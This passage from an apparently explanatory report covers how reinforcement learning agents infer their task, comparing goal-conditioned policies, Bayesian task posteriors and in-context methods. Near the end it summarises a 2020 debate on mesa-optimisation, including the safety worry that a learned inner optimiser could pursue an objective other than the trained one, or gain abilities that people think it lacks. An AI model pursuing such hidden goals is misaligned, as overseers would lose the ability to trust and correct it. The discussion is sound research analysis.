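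Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, give a practical example of a bare label. Some environments generate their levels from a random seed, which a policy could receive as an input. The seed identifies the level but has no meaningful relation to its contents, so learning the right responses to seeds 12 and 13 would not help a network with seed 14. By contrast, Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, note that universal value functions generalise by interpolating over a description of the task. I expect that to work only where similar descriptions call for similar behaviour.

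A new starting point is a weaker test than a new goal. In one experiment, Schaul and colleagues gave every state and every goal an arbitrary label and left some state-goal pairs out of training. The values form a table with a row for each state, a column for each goal and an empty cell for each missing pair. They gave each row and column a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a row's list by a column's list reproduced the known values. The same multiplication filled the empty cells well enough to act on. In a later experiment, where the agent learned the values from experience, about a quarter of the pairs was enough for good generalisation. The arbitrary labels were enough because every goal had appeared in training with some other state. Success from a new starting point can therefore show that the agent has learned a destination and not just a fixed route, but it doesn't show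 that the agent can interpret a goal it has never been given.

When goal descriptions have several parts, an agent can be tested on new combinations of them. An agent trained on "red key", "blue key" and "red ball" can be asked for the blue ball. If it learned a separate response to each phrase, it has no learned response to this one. Bit-flipping with 50 bits is a much larger version of the same test. A random target has almost certainly never come up in training, although each bit has taken both values many times. An agent that reaches such targets must be relating the bits of the goal to the bits of the state, since it could not have stored a response for each target.

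### Results on new goals

Schaul and colleagues also tested goals that the network had not been trained on. In a small grid world where states and goals were images, they trained on a random half of the possible goals, and the network gave useful values for the other half. In a maze with four rooms, they trained only on goals in three rooms and tested on goals in the fourth. The policy scored 24% (±8) on a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and optimal behaviour scores 100%. This is limited generalisation, and the fourth room was not completely unfamiliar, because the network had encountered its cells as states and used the same features for states and goals.

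OGBench makes the problem of new combinations easier to see because it pairs the same mazes with different training data. The agent is a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk to a given place. One dataset records long journeys between random places. The other contains only journeys of up to four cells, so the agent has to join pieces of several journeys. In the largest maze, the distance to the goal can reach 30, according to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025). The numbers are success rates in per cent for two of the six methods that Park and colleagues tested.

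| Maze | Hierarchical method, long journeys | Hierarchical method, short journeys | Contrastive method, long journeys | Contrastive method, short journeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 96 | 94 | 95 | 53 |
| Large | 91 | 67 | 83 | 11 |
| Giant | 65 | 2 | 16 | 0 |

The hierarchical method splits the policy into two levels, one that chooses an intermediate goal and one that walks towards it. It had the best score of the six on short journeys in all three mazes. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains a network to distinguish states that followed an action from states picked at random. If two places never occur in the same recording, the network has no example of one following the other, which probably explains the method's steep drop. The goals are ordinary places in the maze, so these failures concern new pairs of start and goal and don't show that the policies treat the goal input as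 a label.

OGBench's button puzzles come closer to testing new goal values. Pressing a button changes its colour and the colours of its neighbours, and a policy trained only on recordings of random presses has to make a robot arm produce a given pattern. The best method succeeded in 95% of attempts with a 3 by 3 grid, 26% with 4 by 4 and 14% with 4 by 5, while the contrastive method never got above 3%. The 3 by 3 grid has only 512 patterns, so the recordings may well contain them all, and the 95% is weak evidence about unseen goals. The 4 by 5 grid has over a million patterns, and the low scores there could come from a failure to handle new ones, from the greater number of presses that larger grids need, or from both.

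### Asking for an amount of reward

Some policies take the desired amount of reward as their goal. The best-known is Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It trains on recorded episodes to predict each action from recent states, recent actions and the *return-to-go*, which is the sum of the rewards still to come in that episode. At test time, a person enters the return they want. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received and passes the remainder to the model.

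In a corridor with a coin worth 1 at the left end and a coin worth 5 at the right end, a model given a target of 5 goes right, because recorded agents that still had 5 to collect went right. Once it has the coin, the target falls to 0. If an experimenter hid the reward, the target would stay at 5 and the model might keep looking for another coin. The observed reward affects the model's behaviour only by changing how much is left to collect, and the model learns nothing from it about where coins are.

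I would still count this as a goal-conditioned policy, with two reservations. First, the desired return often doesn't determine what to do. A target of ninety payouts applies equally to tasks A and B, and doesn't specify which arm to pull. Second, successive targets differ by exactly the rewards received, so a transformer that can see several of them has a record of its rewards. If it was trained on many tasks, it could use that record to recognise the present task or adapt to it.

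### Turning rewards into a goal before acting

Behavioural foundation models seem to reintroduce reward at test time, because they must be given a reward function. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) defines such a model as an agent that trains on data without rewards and can then produce approximately optimal policies for a large class of reward functions, with no further learning or planning.

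*Forward-backward representations* are one way to build such a model. They start from the successor measure M(s⁺ | s, a), which is the expected number of future visits to state s⁺ after action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The value of an action is the sum of M(s⁺ | s, a) r(s⁺) over all states. The method trains two networks, F and B, so that

M(s⁺ | s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) ρ(s⁺)

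where ρ(s⁺) is the share of the training data that comes from state s⁺, and z is a list of numbers that selects one policy from a large family. Putting this into the sum gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·z, with z = the average of r(s) B(s) over the data

Someone specifies a task by attaching rewards to a sample of recorded states, typically no more than 10,000 according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A program averages r(s) B(s) over the sample to get z, and at every step the agent takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z.

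In Dark Room, the simplest B(s) would be a list of 81 numbers with a 1 for cell s and 0 elsewhere. If the data cover the cells evenly, z is then the list of rewards divided by 81. A single goal cell gives z one non-zero entry. Rewards of 1 in one cell and 0.5 in another give it two, which no single goal cell could express. Actual systems compress the list, so they can represent some reward functions only roughly.

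The rewards here describe the task. They arrive in a batch before the agent moves and don't depend on what it does, and z stays the same while it acts. The agent is therefore goal-conditioned by this report's definitions, even though its goal came from rewards. The training is not entirely reward-free. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it "pseudo reward-free" because it optimises policies for sampled values of z, each of which stands for some reward function. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) makes the result for new goals conditional on z lying within the range sampled in training.

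*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes a related method, HILP, in which the same policy can take either a z that points towards a goal state or a z fitted to rewards. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, compared the two kinds of input on nine OGBench tasks, using HILP's representation for both. The agent succeeded in 37.7% of attempts when it received the goal directly, and in 31.1% when z was fitted to rewards by least squares, the usual method. Tu and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the fit so that high-reward states stand out more clearly from low-reward ones, reached 39.1%. On average, a batch of rewards can therefore specify a goal about as well as the goal itself, although the direct input did better on some of the manipulation tasks.

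They also found that a policy can do very badly with a poor description. When z had 500 numbers, the same trained agent succeeded in 9.2% of attempts in a medium-sized maze with the least-squares z and in 79.6% with the adjusted one, so it could evidently already reach those goals before z was adjusted.

A better z doesn't solve the problem with new combinations. With the adjusted z, HILP's success rate in the medium maze was 87.7% after training on long journeys and 31.3% after training on short ones. The rate for forward-backward representations fell less, from 88.8% to 79.6%, but in the large maze it fell from 63.5% to 45.7%.

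The classification changes if the rewards arrive only as the agent acts. Tu and colleagues describe such a system, OpTI-BFM, which starts out uncertain about the reward function and narrows it down from the rewards it observes. While it is uncertain, it picks a z that would be good if the unknown rewards turned out to be high, which makes it explore. The policy network still only follows z, but the complete system shows reward-driven adaptation because it changes its behaviour in response to observed rewards while the policy's weights stay fixed.

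## How does an agent recognise which of its training tasks it faces?

A goal-conditioned policy has to be given its goal, but an agent that has practised a set of tasks can do without one if it can work out from its own experience which task it faces. Probability theory gives the ideal way to make this inference, and several kinds of neural network learn to approximate it.

### The posterior over tasks

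*Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) derives the probability that an agent faces task w, given its history, for any set of tasks. Bayes' rule multiplies the task's share of the training, p(w), by the probability of that history in task w, then divides by the sum of the same product over all tasks.

The probability of a history is itself a product. The first state s₀ has a certain probability in task w. At each step i the agent then picks an action aᵢ, the environment moves to a new state sᵢ₊₁, and a reward rᵢ follows. The agent's choice can depend only on what it has observed, since it doesn't know w. The factor for that choice is therefore the same in every task and cancels in the division. What remains is

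b(w) ∝ p(w) p₀(s₀ | w) ∏ᵢ P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, w) R(rᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, w)

where P is the probability of the new state, R is the probability of the reward, and ∝ means that the products still need scaling so that they add up to 1. The agent can do this one step at a time. It multiplies its present b(w) by the two newest factors and rescales.

An optimal agent needs nothing else from its history, apart from the current state. The chance that an action leads to some new state is the average of that chance over all tasks, weighted by b(w), and the same goes for the expected reward. The next belief follows from the present one and the newest observation. Two histories that end in the same state with the same belief therefore have the same prospects under any plan, and the same action is best after both. (In a lifetime of fixed length the agent must also know how many steps remain, because exploring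 is worth less near the end.)

In the slot machine the state never changes, so only the reward factor affects the belief. Here is the belief after three misses in a row, starting from even odds.

| Latest pull | Product for task A | Product for task B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Miss on arm 1 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Miss on arm 2 | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 | 0.5 |
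| Miss on arm 3 | 0.045 × 0.9 = 0.0405 | 0.045 × 0.9 = 0.0405 | 0.5 |

The second miss returns the agent to its initial belief about which task it faces, so it will now act as if it had never pulled an arm. The misses in the third row leave that belief unchanged because arm 3 pays out equally rarely in both tasks. Pulling it brings few payouts and no information about the task, so an agent that considers only A and B never has a reason to try it.

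### When arm 3 is the good one

In task C, arm 3 pays with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.1. The agent that considers only A and B tries arm 1, probably misses, switches to arm 2, probably misses again, and is back at even odds. It gets about 10 payouts per hundred pulls. It also never settles on A or B. In the long run, the probability it assigns to the likelier of the two is 0.5 or 0.9 about 94% of the time, because the next miss usually cancels the effect of a lucky payout.

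An outside observer would soon suspect that neither task A nor task B is running. Ten misses on arm 1 and ten on arm 2 have a probability of about 1 in 29 billion in either task, compared with about 1 in 8 in task C. The posterior does not show this, because the scaling step makes the probabilities of A and B add up to 1 however badly both tasks fit.

Even a tiny initial probability for C would be enough for the agent to learn to choose arm 3. Suppose it starts at one in a million. Each pair of misses, one on arm 1 and one on arm 2, multiplies the odds of C against either A or B by 9. After six such pairs, C is slightly more probable than A or B, and arm 3 becomes the best choice. If C's initial probability is exactly zero, it stays zero whatever the agent observes, because each update only multiplies it.

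An agent that keeps a separate estimate for each arm doesn't have this problem. Suppose it estimates an arm's payout rate as (payouts + 1) / (pulls + 2), which starts at 0.5. A miss on arm 1 lowers its estimate to 0.33 and leaves the other two at 0.5, so the agent may well try arm 3 next, which is the right move in task C but wastes a pull in task B. The agent that considers only A and B makes better use of the same miss, because it expects arm 2 to pay with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

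The tallying agent pulls every arm ten times before it commits, and its results show how large the trade-off can be. The figures are average payouts in a hundred pulls.

| | Task A or B | Task C |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only A and B | 89 to 90 | 10 |
| Tallies each arm separately | 74 | 74 |

An agent can find arm 3 without giving up that much. If it starts with equal probabilities for tasks A, B and C, it would do well on all three and waste only a pull or two on average. It would still be a task identifier, but with a longer list of tasks. So an agent that finds arm 3 may have learned about each arm separately, or it may have had task C on its list.

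### Training a network to hold a belief

With two tasks and known payout rates, the calculation is easy. In most environments it is infeasible, because nobody can write down P and R or add up the products over every possible task. Humplik and colleagues therefore divide the agent into two networks. The belief module estimates the posterior from the history. The policy module chooses an action from the current state and the belief module's internal summary of that estimate, and in most of the experiments it also has its own memory.

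The belief module learns from labels, which are available in every lifetime because whoever designs the training also sets the tasks. Its loss is −log b̂(w), where b̂(w) is the probability that the module gave to the true task. This loss trains the module to output the posterior, even though Bayes' rule doesn't appear in it. For example, nine in ten training lifetimes that begin with a miss on arm 1 are task B. The module minimises its average loss over those lifetimes by predicting B with probability 0.9 after the miss, which is the correct posterior.

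Humplik and colleagues call such labels *privileged information*, because the trained agent has to work without them. The most informative label they tried is a description of the task, such as the location of the goal or the payout rate of every bandit arm. They also tried less informative labels, such as the task's index number in the training set or the action that an expert on that task would take. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy module without changing the belief module's weights. The agent's own choices cancel out of the posterior, so the belief module can also train on data that earlier versions of the policy collected.

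The comparison agent was a recurrent network similar to RL², trained without labels. Both agents trained on 100 tasks in most environments and were tested on 1,000 others. In one environment, a simulated cheetah had to run at an unknown speed. In another, a rolling robot had to find a hidden target from random rewards that came more often near the target. The agent whose belief module had learned from task descriptions beat every agent without labels in all four of the main environments. It had no such advantage in a simpler search task when training used only fresh data. Humplik and colleagues attribute this to the belief module training inefficiently without older data.

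In their hardest environment, *Numpad*, a rolling robot must visit up to four neighbouring tiles on a 3 by 3 grid in a secret order. The secret order is one of 704 possibilities. The agent has to remember which partial sequences worked and which failed, sometimes for more than a hundred steps. Task descriptions again made the best labels, but index numbers and expert actions also helped.

Because the belief module outputs probabilities, Humplik and colleagues could watch them change during an episode. Once the agent had found that the first tile was in the bottom left corner and the second was next to it, it assigned most of the probability for the third tile to the neighbours of those two. It had learned that sequences run through neighbouring tiles. Agents trained on 90% of the sequences (about 630) still did worse on the remaining 10%, although these followed the same rule, so the ability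 to recognise trained tasks carried over only partly to new tasks from the same family.

### Acting on one guess or on the whole belief

One way for an agent to use its belief about the task is *posterior sampling*, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with many steps. The agent draws a single task at random, according to the probability it assigns to each, and acts for a whole episode as if it were certain of that task. If the episode goes badly, the belief changes and the next draw will probably differ.

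*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEARL, which works this way. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a landmark and a common benchmark for later methods. One network turns each recorded step into a rough guess about z, a list of numbers that represents the task, then combines the guesses into one probability distribution. The order of the steps doesn't affect the result, just as the counter m for the slot machine depends only on how many of each outcome have occurred. The agent draws a z from this distribution, and its policy π(a | s, z) uses it for an episode. Internally, this is a goal-conditioned policy whose goal comes from the agent's own record.

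Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on a point robot that had to find a goal somewhere on a semicircle, with a reward only near the goal. They trained the agent on 100 goals and tested it on 100 others. It began to adapt after about five attempts. A version that replaced the distribution over z with a single best guess failed because it could not try different hypotheses from one episode to the next. During training, the agent had the help of a reward that continuously measured its closeness to the goal.

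An agent wastes effort if it commits to one guess about its task at a time. When Humplik and colleagues ran PEARL on the semicircle, it went to a single point in each episode and tried another in the next if it found no reward. Their own agent searched as much of the semicircle as it could in each episode and skipped the parts it had already searched, so it found the goal much sooner.

*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) also conditions the policy on the whole belief, but trains the belief without labels. A recurrent network turns the history into a distribution over z, and a second network, the decoder, predicts past and future states and rewards from z. A z that encoded only the past would predict the future poorly, so training favours a z that captures which task is running. The policy receives the centre and spread of the distribution, so it can act differently when it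 is unsure. The decoder is needed only in training.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested agents in a small grid world where the goal was in an unknown cell and each episode lasted 15 steps. They compared how many episodes the agents needed to match a policy that knew the goal from the start. The Bayes-optimal agent matched it from the second episode, VariBAD from the third and posterior sampling from about the sixth. The decoder's predictions also matched an ideal searcher's beliefs. The predicted chance of a reward fell to zero in each cell the agent had visited, and the uncertainty about z almost disappeared once the agent found the goal.

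The difference matters most when the first episode counts. In a test with only two tasks, making a simulated robot run forwards or backwards, VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL began to do well only in the third because of how it explores. All three could end up behaving the same way, but an observer who watched only the first two episodes might wrongly conclude that PEARL, unlike the other two, was learning the task from scratch instead of recognising it.

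Zintgraf and colleagues expect two failures on tasks unlike those in training. The inferred belief will be wrong, and the policy won't respond properly to a kind of belief it was never trained on. They suggest that the decoder's errors could serve as a warning, which would help with task C. A decoder that had learned A and B would predict a payout on arm 1 or arm 2 about half the time or more, so a long series of misses would indicate a problem even while the posterior stayed between 0.5 and 0.9.

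### Predicting the best action

A network can also predict the best action without first identifying the task. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) train a transformer on examples with three parts: a record D of interactions with some task, a state s from the same task, and the best action a* in that state. The loss is −log M(a* | s, D), where M is the probability that the transformer gives to the best action. They call the result a *decision-pretrained transformer*. Algorithm distillation needs records of an agent that improves, but here D may come from random actions, because a* comes from an optimal policy for that task.

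The transformer never has to name the task, but the posterior is implicit in its answers. To minimise the loss, it must give each action the probability that this action is best, given the record:

M(a | s, D) = Σ_w p(w | D) π*_w(a | s)

where π*_w is the best policy for task w. In the slot machine, after a miss on arm 1, the best arm is arm 2 in nine training examples out of ten and arm 1 in the tenth. A perfectly trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the agent then draws its action from these probabilities, it does the same as an agent that draws a task from the posterior and takes that task's best action. It therefore explores, although no training example rewarded exploration.

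Lee and colleagues prove that the two procedures produce the same behaviour if the model fits the training distribution exactly and whoever collected the records chose actions without knowing the task. In tasks with many steps, the model must also condition on the states and actions of the current episode. Otherwise it could in effect draw a new hypothesis at each step, heading for one possible goal and then for a different one. The version in their experiments leaves out the current episode's states and actions, so it only approximates posterior sampling in such tasks.

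The experiments mostly support the theory. On five-armed machines with random average payouts, the transformer explored about as well as Thompson sampling and another standard method over 500 pulls. In another set of machines, a hidden rule linked the payouts of different arms. The training records came from a Thompson sampler that ignored this link, yet the transformer learned to exploit it and did much better than the sampler. It could do so because the best-action labels reflected the link, and under a posterior over such machines, a payout on one arm is evidence about the others.

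Lee and colleagues trained a transformer on 80 goals in a 10 by 10 Dark Room and tested it on the other 20. Given a record of random moves that had earned an average reward of 1.1, the transformer earned 61.5. If the record contained a step onto the goal, it went straight there.

Posterior sampling cannot explain this last result if the 80 trained goals are the only possibilities. A reward at one of the 20 other cells has zero probability under every trained goal, so all the products in Bayes' rule are zero and can't be rescaled to sum to one. The transformer must have learned a more general connection between the cell where a reward occurred and the moves that lead there. This connection fits the training data as well as a list of the 80 goals would, and the theorem doesn't determine which one a real network learns.

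The guarantee on performance has the same limit. Lee and colleagues bound the expected *regret*, which is the reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the task from the start. The bound is proportional to the largest ratio of a task's probability in testing to its probability in training. Task C has zero probability in training, so the bound is infinite. A perfectly trained model would give arm 3 a probability of zero after any record possible in A or B. A real transformer's output never reaches zero, so it might pull arm 3 by accident, but a payout there is equally likely in A and B and wouldn't make the model more likely to pull that arm again.

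### Evidence other than reward

The posterior over tasks has a factor for the first state, one for each later state, and one for rewards. Any of these factors can identify the task.

Appearance works through the first state. A colour that always differs between the tasks settles the matter before the first pull, and a weaker cue combines with the rewards. Suppose four in five machines are red in task A and one in five in task B. A red machine then raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8, and a miss on arm 1 lowers it to 0.31. Without the colour, the same miss would have lowered it to 0.1, so an agent that knows about colours gives up on arm 1 less readily. (It would still try arm 2 next.)

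An agent can also identify its task from the dynamics, the way the environment responds to actions. In one task family from Rakelly and colleagues, robots with different physical properties all have to walk forwards and are rewarded by the same rule. The robots differ in how their bodies move after a given action, which the agent can observe directly. It could adapt its gait to a heavy leg within a few steps, even without seeing any rewards.

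Numpad instead gives cues through its tiles, which light up when the robot steps on them in the correct order and all go dark after a mistake. The robot earns a reward only the first time it completes a given part of the sequence. An agent could therefore work out most of the sequence from the lights, so a rising score in Numpad is poor evidence that the agent relies on rewards.

Someone else's actions can also reveal the task, so the proof in Lee and colleagues requires that whoever collected the records didn't know the task. If an expert pulls arm 2 ninety times, the record points to task B even with the payouts deleted. Lee and colleagues trained a second transformer on records that contained varying shares of expert actions. It did better than the first on new records of this type, presumably because it had learned to treat frequent actions as probably good.

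Agents usually infer the task partly from their actions, but CRAFT, introduced by Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025) in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, uses only states and rewards. One part of a transformer processes the sequence of states, another processes the rewards, and a third step combines them into a distribution over the task. The policy receives this distribution, or belief, as input. As in VariBAD, the belief is trained to predict states and rewards, and the policy's training doesn't change it. Soufi Enavati and colleagues want the belief to describe the environment without depending on how one particular policy acts. Such a belief could also be trained on demonstrations without recorded actions. They report faster adaptation and better generalisation than comparable methods on MetaWorld ML-10, a set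 of robot-arm tasks.

CRAFT assumes that the states show what the actions did. That is plausible for a robot arm, whose position shows where the last command moved it, but it fails for the slot machine, where the state is always the same. There, a list of payouts alone fits an agent pulling arm 1 in task A exactly as well as an agent pulling arm 2 in task B.

### Do ordinary recurrent agents track the posterior?

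The methods described so far build a belief into the agent or into its training examples. An agent like RL² has a hidden state and is trained to collect reward, but no belief is built in. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such an agent learns to act like a Bayes-optimal one, and whether it does so through similar internal steps.

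They chose 14 families of small tasks for which they could calculate the ideal behaviour. In ten of them, the network had to predict the next in a series of random observations, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, it played two-armed slot machines. Each lifetime had 20 steps. For the prediction tasks, they compared the network's probabilities with the ideal ones at each step. For the slot machines, they compared total rewards rather than individual choices, because several choices can be equally good.

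After training, the behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the ideal in all the families. Different training runs differed somewhat at first, then converged on the same behaviour. This is stronger evidence than RL²'s average scores on slot machines because the predictions matched the ideal step by step, but it is limited to problems simple enough to have a known solution.

To compare the network with the ideal agent internally, Mikulik and colleagues gave both the same sequence of inputs and recorded their memories after every step. For a coin, the ideal agent's memory is just the number of heads and tails. They then trained a small translator network to convert one agent's memory into the other's, and checked how closely the translated memory matched the real one and whether it led to the same outputs.

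Translation from the network to the ideal agent worked very well, so the network's hidden state contained the information in the counts. In the other direction, the translated memory didn't always produce the right outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this happens because the network stores more than it needs. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but they may leave the network in different hidden states, and nobody can tell which from the counts alone. In the slot machine with tasks A and B, a miss on arm 1 and a miss on arm 2 cancel out in either order, but a trained network's hidden state might still depend on which came first.

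A researcher may be able to read the posterior from a network's memory even if the network doesn't use it. On the slot machines, the memory of an untrained network often translated about as well as that of a trained one. A large random network tends to reach a different hidden state for each history, so a capable translator can compute the counts from that state. Agreement in outputs is stronger evidence than memory alone.

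Mikulik and colleagues also drew the test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the match with the ideal agent holds for familiar kinds of task. The implications depend on how wide that distribution was. In one family of tasks, each arm's payout rate could be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the other arm's. The ideal agent for these tasks needs to remember only the number of payouts and misses on each arm, the same record that an agent with a separate estimate for each arm would keep.

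## Is recognising a task different in kind from learning it?

An agent that seems to learn by keeping a separate estimate for each arm is also identifying its task, as is an agent that weighs task A against task B. The first agent's estimate, (payouts + 1) / (pulls + 2), follows from a posterior over infinitely many possible tasks. Suppose an arm's payout rate p could be any number from 0 to 1, with all rates equally likely at the start. After k payouts in n pulls, Bayes' rule gives each rate a weight proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and the average of p under those weights is exactly (k + 1) / (n + 2).

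### The case for a difference of degree

The table gives the payout an agent should expect from each arm after a single miss on arm 1. Only the list of possible machines changes from row to row, and every machine on a list starts out equally likely.

| Machines the agent considers possible | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks A and B | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Tasks A, B and C | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
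| Each arm pays at 0.9 or 0.1, independently (8 machines) | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each arm pays at any rate from 0 to 1, independently | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The agent in the top row switches immediately to arm 2 and ignores arm 3, as a recogniser would. The agent in the bottom row has no preference between arms 2 and 3 and has only slightly lowered its estimate of arm 1, as an agent learning from scratch might. Both agents apply Bayes' rule, and it is hard to say which row marks the change from recognition to learning.

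Training doesn't separate recognising a task from learning it either. The decision-pretrained transformer of Lee and colleagues minimises its loss by averaging the best policies for all training tasks, weighting each by its task's posterior probability, whether there are two tasks or infinitely many.

Even the longest list in the table is incomplete. A machine could pay on arm 1 at even-numbered turns and on arm 2 at odd-numbered turns. An agent that switched arms at the right moments would win every time, but the agent in the bottom row gives each arm a single fixed rate and cannot represent the alternation. It fails for the same reason the agent in the top row fails on task C.

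But if tallying payouts counts as identifying a task, so does a great deal of other learning, and saying that an agent identifies its task no longer rules much out. The claim has content only if the list of possible tasks is fixed in advance as the set the agent trained on. The claim can then be false of real networks. For example, the Dark Room transformer in Lee and colleagues went to goal cells that were not among its 80 training goals, so its effective list was longer than its training list.

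### The case for a difference in kind

The equivalence does not account for how much memory and computation an agent needs. For tasks A and B, the agent needs the counter m and two stored responses, "pull arm 1" and "pull arm 2". For Dark Room, it could store 81 routes. But if each of the 80 cells around the starting cell may also contain a wall, there are 2⁸⁰ possible layouts, about a million billion billion, and no network can store a route for each. To do well, the agent has to build a policy for the present maze from the evidence rather than retrieve a finished one, which requires a procedure that keeps track of the walls it has bumped into and works out a way around them.

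Retrieval and construction also fail on different tasks. A lookup has nothing suitable to return for a task missing from its list. A route-finding procedure can handle a maze that wasn't in training, as long as the maze obeys the rules the procedure relies on.

The two cases are compatible, because the first is about which actions are best given the evidence and the second is about how a network of limited size computes them. A network that plays A and B perfectly might contain a two-entry list, or a broader learning procedure that training has biased towards those two machines.

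Recognition also requires some computation. With three arms and two outcomes, each pull adds one of six possible entries to the record, so ten pulls can produce about 60 million different records. A recogniser must compress its record into something like m before it can look anything up.

### The 2020 exchange over Botvinick's networks

In 2020 Adam Scholl wrote a post about work by Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research. Botvinick had said in an interview that his group trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks and found, apparently to their surprise, that the network had become a second reinforcement learning algorithm. Like the earlier networks of Wang and colleagues, it kept improving with fixed weights. A 2018 paper from the group gave three conditions for this second algorithm to emerge: the system has a memory, a reinforcement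 learning algorithm trains its weights, and the training tasks resemble one another.

Scholl considered this a relatively clear example of *mesa-optimisation*, in which a training process produces a system that is itself an optimiser. AI safety researchers worry that the inner optimiser might pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that basic theory predicts the result. A slot machine player cannot see which arm is good. The usual model for such situations is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* describes an environment with a state that the agent doesn't see. The agent receives observations that depend on that state, and the reward is a special kind of observation. A policy maps the history of observations, including rewards, to an action. On this account, a policy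 that remembers which arm paid is no more remarkable than a Pong player that looks at the ball, because good play on a slot machine requires a memory of past rewards and reinforcement learning tends to find good play.

Shah thought it equally reasonable to say that the network conditions on its observations and to say that training had produced a separate learning algorithm. But he objected to treating the result as evidence that the weights contain a search algorithm, because a policy that had memorised good responses could behave identically on the training tasks.

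Scholl answered that the researchers knew the field well and had still been surprised, and that Duan and colleagues had described RL² in much the same terms. He also pointed to the two-step task, which was designed to separate planning from merely repeating rewarded actions. But a two-entry list produces the same result on that task, so it supports him less than he thought. The mazes in RL² are a better example. Scholl found it hard to imagine how a network could reliably find its way through them without doing something that deserves to be called searching. But "searching" could mean walking around until the target appears, which is not the kind of internal search Shah had in mind.

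Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the term mesa-optimisation, agreed with Shah on the main point. He said that the finding was not new and was not evidence about the internal structure of models. This puzzled Scholl, because Hubinger's paper had cited RL² as one of the closest things to a mesa-optimiser in existing research. But the two positions are consistent, because RL² can be a leading candidate for containing an optimiser even if its behaviour doesn't establish that it does.

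In a related discussion, Hubinger argued that training can change the weights only after the network has acted and received its reward, so if choosing a good action requires some learning first, the network has to do that learning itself. Another commenter objected that training can also update the weights after every step. A policy without memory could then store its tallies in the weights, although ordinary weight updates might be a clumsy way to store them. This objection doesn't apply to tests with frozen weights.

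Readers disagreed partly about how sophisticated the network's rule had to be. One suggested that a crude rule might be enough: nine times in ten, pick the image that has brought the most reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise pick at random. Another replied that such a rule is suboptimal and that these networks instead learn the *sufficient statistics* of the Bayes-optimal solution, which summarise the history while keeping everything relevant to choosing well.

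An even cruder rule for tasks A and B is to repeat an arm after a payout and switch to the other after a miss. It averages about 82 payouts per hundred pulls, against 89 or 90 for an agent that uses the posterior. It also abandons arm 1 after one miss that follows twenty payouts, which such an agent would never do. The close match with ideal behaviour that Mikulik and colleagues found later in 2020 is therefore evidence for the reply about sufficient statistics, at least on small problems. But it leaves the main question open, because a recogniser's counter m and a learner's tallies are both sufficient statistics.

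Another commenter distinguished "task location", where a system knows what to do in many environments and only has to find out which one it is in, from "task learning", where it gains new capabilities as it runs. The commenter put slot machines firmly under location, but conceded that the two categories blur, since a network may cope with situations between those it trained on. The commenter also conceded that people might come to call anything a system can do "location" once they understand it.

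A follow-up post used a weather-forecasting program to show how the distinction can blur. If rainy days always come in pairs, the program only has to learn one regularity. If rainy spells vary in length, its forecasts improve as a spell goes on, which looks a little like learning. If the patterns themselves keep changing, a good forecaster must adapt to so many of them that it starts to resemble a general learning algorithm. The post still described the distinction as meaningful, and suggested that a language model shown a few sums is more likely recognising that the text is about arithmetic than learning arithmetic.

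The distinction mattered to the participants because people might consider a system safe when it lacks some ability, and task learning could later supply that ability. Restricting the system to task location would only partly solve this problem, because people might also misjudge the extent of its existing abilities.

### Marks on algorithm distillation

In 2022 Sam Marks argued that the experiments of Laskin and colleagues don't show that their transformer had learned a reinforcement learning algorithm. One of his objections was that 81 goal positions in one empty room are different tasks only in an extremely narrow sense. This matters because in-context reinforcement learning, as Moeini and colleagues describe it, is supposed to work on new tasks, so whether a system qualifies depends partly on what counts as a new task.

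He also thought the tasks were too simple. He suggested that the transformer could succeed in Dark Room with a rule like this: if the context contains an episode that ended with a reward, go to where the agent finished that episode, and otherwise move more or less at random.

Suppose the agent starts at column 5, row 5, and the hidden goal is at column 7, row 2. In the first episode, it wanders onto the goal near the end and stays there. In the second, it moves two columns across and three rows down, reaches the goal on its fifth step, and collects a reward of 16 over the remaining time. If it had crossed the goal in the first episode and kept walking, the rule would have to refer to where the agent was rewarded instead of where the episode ended. Marks added that the model probably acts less competently when the record in its context looks like early training, which would make its improvement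 more gradual.

This rule is awkward to classify.

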